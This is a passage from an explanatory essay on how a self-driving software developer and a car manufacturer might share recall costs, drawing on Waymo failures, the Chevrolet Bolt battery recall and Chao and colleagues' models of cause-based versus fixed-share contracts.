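When a driving model misses a stopped lorry, there is no damaged part to see, such as a torn tab. An engineer has to explain why the model failed in this scene although it handled thousands of similar ones.

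Replaying the scene with the old and new versions of the software can show which change triggered the failure, but not necessarily which firm was at fault. Waymo's school-bus problem arose from a new prediction method combined with an older feature for giving way. Suppose a developer had written the prediction method and a manufacturer had written the feature. The manufacturer could point out that the cars had behaved properly until the predictions changed. The developer could answer that its predictions were better overall and that no car should give way to a school bus by driving past it. Either restoring the old prediction method or changing the feature would have solved the problem. The Bolt fires also required two defects, but LG was responsible for both.

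Even a company with full access may not be able to isolate one cause. In its June report, Waymo attributed the construction-zone failures to giving too much priority to other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". In an alliance, a developer might be responsible for recognition and a manufacturer for setting the priorities, so who pays a very large bill could depend on which of these failed, or whether both did.

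Showing that poor training data caused a failure is even harder. The developer could add the missing scenes, retrain the model and see whether the fault disappears. But two training runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently in rare scenes, so one successful run is weak evidence. Several runs would be more convincing, and usually only the developer can do them.

### Fixed shares or payment by cause

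Chao, Iravani and Savaskan used a model to compare ways for a manufacturer and a supplier to share the cost of a recall. Each firm makes one component and can spend money to reduce its failure rate, but neither can observe the other's effort. If either component fails, the whole product must be recalled. The firms can either pay fixed shares of the cost or pay for a root-cause analysis and charge the firm whose component failed.

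In a simplified example, two firms' components each have an independent 20% chance of a fault that would cause a $100 million recall. The first fault to appear triggers the recall, and the firms pay for only one recall. The chance of a recall is 36%, so the expected cost is $36 million. If the supplier eliminated the risk of a fault in its component, the expected cost would fall to $20 million, so doing this is worth $16 million to the two firms together.

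| Rule | Supplier's expected bill now | After it removes its fault | The most it would spend on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer pays everything | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Each firm pays half | $18 million | $10 million | $8 million |
| The firm at fault pays everything | $18 million | $0 | $18 million |

When the firms split recall costs equally, the supplier spends too little on preventing faults because half of the benefit goes to the manufacturer. When the firm at fault pays, the supplier may spend slightly too much, because preventing its own fault saves it the whole bill even though the manufacturer's fault might have caused a recall anyway. Chao and colleagues find both effects in their fuller model. Overspending wastes the firms' money, but it is a much smaller worry for other road users, who would prefer the safer product.

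Their solution is to combine the two rules. If the product fails before an agreed date, the firms look for the cause and the one at fault pays. After that date, they pay fixed shares. For two identical firms, the best date falls at a fraction *T* of the product's life,

*T* = −ln(1 − *Λe*^(−*Λ*))/*Λ*,

where *Λ* is the total failure rate over that life when both firms make the efficient effort. If *Λ* is 0.1, which means about a 10% chance of a recall, *T* is 0.95. For a product that lasts ten years, the firms would pay by cause for the first nine and a half. If *Λ* is 0.45, they would switch to fixed shares after seven and a half years. The rarer recalls are, the closer the best contract comes to always paying by cause.

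The combined rule improves only slightly on fixed shares on average. *External Quality Cost Sharing Contracts in Supply Chains* (Chao, 2007), an earlier version of the work, tested 17,280 combinations of assumptions. On average, fixed shares raised the firms' total costs 0.76% above the ideal, and the combined rule raised them 0.39%. The worst cases differed more, with the product's failure rate up to 227% above the ideal under fixed shares and up to 125% above it under the combined rule.

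Another of the contracts always requires a search for the cause but charges the firm at fault only part of the bill. On average, it led the firms to spend too much on quality, which made the product about 8% better than the ideal but cost 37% more. Partial payment can still be useful when the supplier is small. In 2003 Volkswagen spent $83 million recalling about 500,000 cars with faulty ignition coils. The coils' supplier, Bremi, had estimated annual revenue of $40 million, so it could hardly have paid the full amount.

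A manufacturer that cannot judge a supplier's quality can also offer it a choice of contracts. In Chao's analysis, a supplier with a low failure rate picks the contract with a larger fixed share and a longer period in which it pays according to cause, because it expects few failures and gets better terms overall. A less reliable supplier prefers the other contract. A manufacturer could therefore learn something about a driving model it cannot inspect from the contract the developer picks.

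These results all assume that root-cause analysis always identifies the right component and that the two components never cause a failure jointly. Both assumptions suit the Bolt's battery much better than a driving model. Chao describes earlier work by Baiman and colleagues on products whose failures engineers cannot trace to one part. The firms then share the cost whatever the cause. A single model that turns camera images into steering commands is close to such a product, at least where the failure also depends on the manufacturer's brakes or sensors. Fixed shares therefore look more attractive for driving software than the main result suggests, though payment by cause still suits a broken radar.

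### Does paying by cause discourage a firm from finding the cause?

Trying to share the cost of a recall can prompt an investigation of the fault. When Lenovo recalled laptop batteries that Sanyo had made, customers received new ones, but neither company knew why the old ones had overheated. According to Chao and colleagues, a detailed analysis took place only after Lenovo wanted Sanyo to share the cost. A manufacturer that has already changed its product may have little other reason to investigate an old fault.

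But the same rule gives the other firm a reason to keep the cause unclear. Suppose a recall costs $100 million, the firm at fault pays everything, and the two split the bill equally if nobody finds the cause. Both firms think there is a 70% chance that the developer's model was at fault. The developer will pay $50 million if the cause stays unknown, but expects to pay $70 million if someone finds it. The manufacturer expects to save $20 million if someone finds the cause, but it cannot replay the model to investigate. If the chance were 30%, the developer would be the one to gain from finding the cause.

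The developer also needs to know the cause to repair its model. It will investigate anyway if getting the system back on the road is worth more than $20 million to it. But it could investigate privately, send a repair and tell the manufacturer only that the new version performs better. Making firms pay according to the cause therefore probably discourages them from sharing their findings more than from investigating. Chao and colleagues' model can't be used to test this, because in it the analysis always finds the cause and neither firm can hide it.

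The Bolt case is mildly reassuring, since LG helped to find a cause that cost it $1.9 billion. But GM could examine the burned cars itself, so LG could not have hidden the evidence. A developer that alone holds the model, the training data and the replay tools could withhold evidence much more easily. If the public report's description of the cause may decide who pays $100 million, both firms' lawyers will want to keep it vague, and other brands that use the same model will learn less from it.

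Changing the rule for unexplained failures would help. If the developer had to pay 80% whenever it could not show the cause, it would expect to save $10 million by investigating and sharing the result. The manufacturer would need a similar penalty for withholding its brake logs and recordings, because otherwise it could profit from keeping the cause unknown. An honest developer would sometimes pay for a failure nobody could explain, so it would probably charge more for its software.
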